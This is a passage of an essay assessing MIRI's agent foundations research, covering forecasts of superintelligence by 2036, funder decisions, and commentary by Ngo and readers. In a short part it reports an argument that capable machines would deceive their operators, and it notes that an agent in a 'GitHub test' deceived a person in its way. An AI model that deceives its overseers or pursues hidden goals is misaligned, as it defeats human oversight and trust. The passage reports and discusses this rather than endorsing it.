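Superintelligence would count as transformative AI, so his estimate bears directly on whether the advisers' case will come about by 2036. If the chance is one in three in the first year and only 10% in each of the next nine, the chance of reaching 2036 without superintelligence is 0.667 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. The condition then has roughly a 74% chance of being met. Even if the chance were zero after the first year, the total would be one in three, more than three times the 10% minimum Karnofsky gave in 2016. These estimates assume that companies continue at their current pace, which MIRI now hopes to prevent.

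Two of the advisers behind the condition later held senior roles in AI development: Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic. In the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers working on existing methods played a major part in advancing AI over the decade and helped the three leading AGI companies. If so, both advisers helped deep learning succeed. That makes their judgement of the theory less impressive as a forecast of the route AI would take, though it doesn't make the judgement wrong.

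### Mistimed work

The simplest judgement of the record is that MIRI's theory came at the wrong time. MIRI's leaders gave up on it for lack of time, and deep learning prevailed. A MIRI employee commenting on the 2025 fundraiser wrote that a later, ambitious research project with many people had produced essentially nothing, though the employee thought it had been the right bet. Outsiders are often harsher. One commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* could not name any breakthrough in alignment that MIRI had made in 25 years.

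Ngo puts part of the blame on the funder. He thinks MIRI's early warnings were strong evidence that it understood the problem deeply, and that a donor looking for rare successes should have funded it "to excess". In 2016 the funder gave MIRI half as much as it had given the Future of Life Institute the year before, and about a tenth of what it gave Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups nearly $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Ngo acknowledges that he has a stake in the question, because he is now an agent foundations researcher. He was fairly dismissive of the field for his first five years in AI safety.

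Whether more money in 2016 would have helped depends on what MIRI would have done with it. Wei Dai told Ngo that MIRI had planned to have a small team build a self-improving Friendly AI, and that extra money would have paid for an attempt. When Ngo asked for evidence that the plan still existed in 2016, Wei Dai cited MIRI's statement from about 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and Jessica Taylor's later account that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo replied that the plan at least began with theory, where failure did little harm. He contrasted this with the $30 million for OpenAI, which by one press count was more than a fifth of all the donations OpenAI ever received.

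Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying in an interview that he "did [his] crying in 2015", and took this to mean he had realised superintelligence would arrive before a solution to alignment. If that is correct, at least one of the agenda's main backers thought it would probably fail while donors were paying to expand it in 2016 and 2017. But this is one reader's interpretation of a remark made years afterwards, and Yudkowsky could have despaired of alignment without expecting AGI within a particular number of years.

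### Useful concepts and early warnings

The MIRI employee also called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI safety discuss agents. Ngo's example, from the wider community around MIRI, is the idea that a trained system may have goals that differ from its training objective. He thinks this idea is now so familiar that people forget how new it was. A commenter traced work on deception and on such hidden goals more to theoretical research than to machine learning.

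These defenders mostly talk about concepts. In the same discussion, a reader listed several promising theories, including some about what an agent is, and said none was ready to put into AI systems. Ngo counted two of them as agent foundations and did not dispute that none was ready. This fits the advisers' judgement fairly well, since a shared vocabulary reduces the risks from advanced AI only indirectly.

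MIRI's warnings have a stronger record. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein argued that a capable machine would have reason to deceive its operators, and the agent in the GitHub test deceived a person who was in its way. By the autumn of 2026, according to MIRI, AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown of the industry. At the 2026 lectures where Christiano spoke, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, said that superintelligence was closer than he had believed and that nobody knew how to control it.

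But the warnings are a poor argument for the value of the theorems. Yudkowsky had been writing about the alignment problem since 2001, more than a decade before the agenda, and recognizing that a system might lie does not require logical induction.

A dispute under the 2025 fundraiser involved the same distinction. A critic complained that MIRI had misjudged deep learning and then kept its conclusions unchanged. The employee replied that Yudkowsky had been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI, and that the method had never mattered to the argument that it would be dangerous. This is a reasonable defence of the warning but not of the research, for which the method mattered a great deal.

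Another objection in the comments on Ngo's essay was that the theory may have come too early. One commenter pointed out that steam engines existed for more than a century before thermodynamics, and that early physicists needed real engines to measure. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine relied on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, but agreed that the science had depended heavily on the engineering. Karnofsky had made a similar argument in 2011. On this view, the theorists whom Tallinn and Moskovitz fund now are better placed than MIRI was in 2014 because they have capable systems to study, though they may have very little time to study them if Christiano is right.
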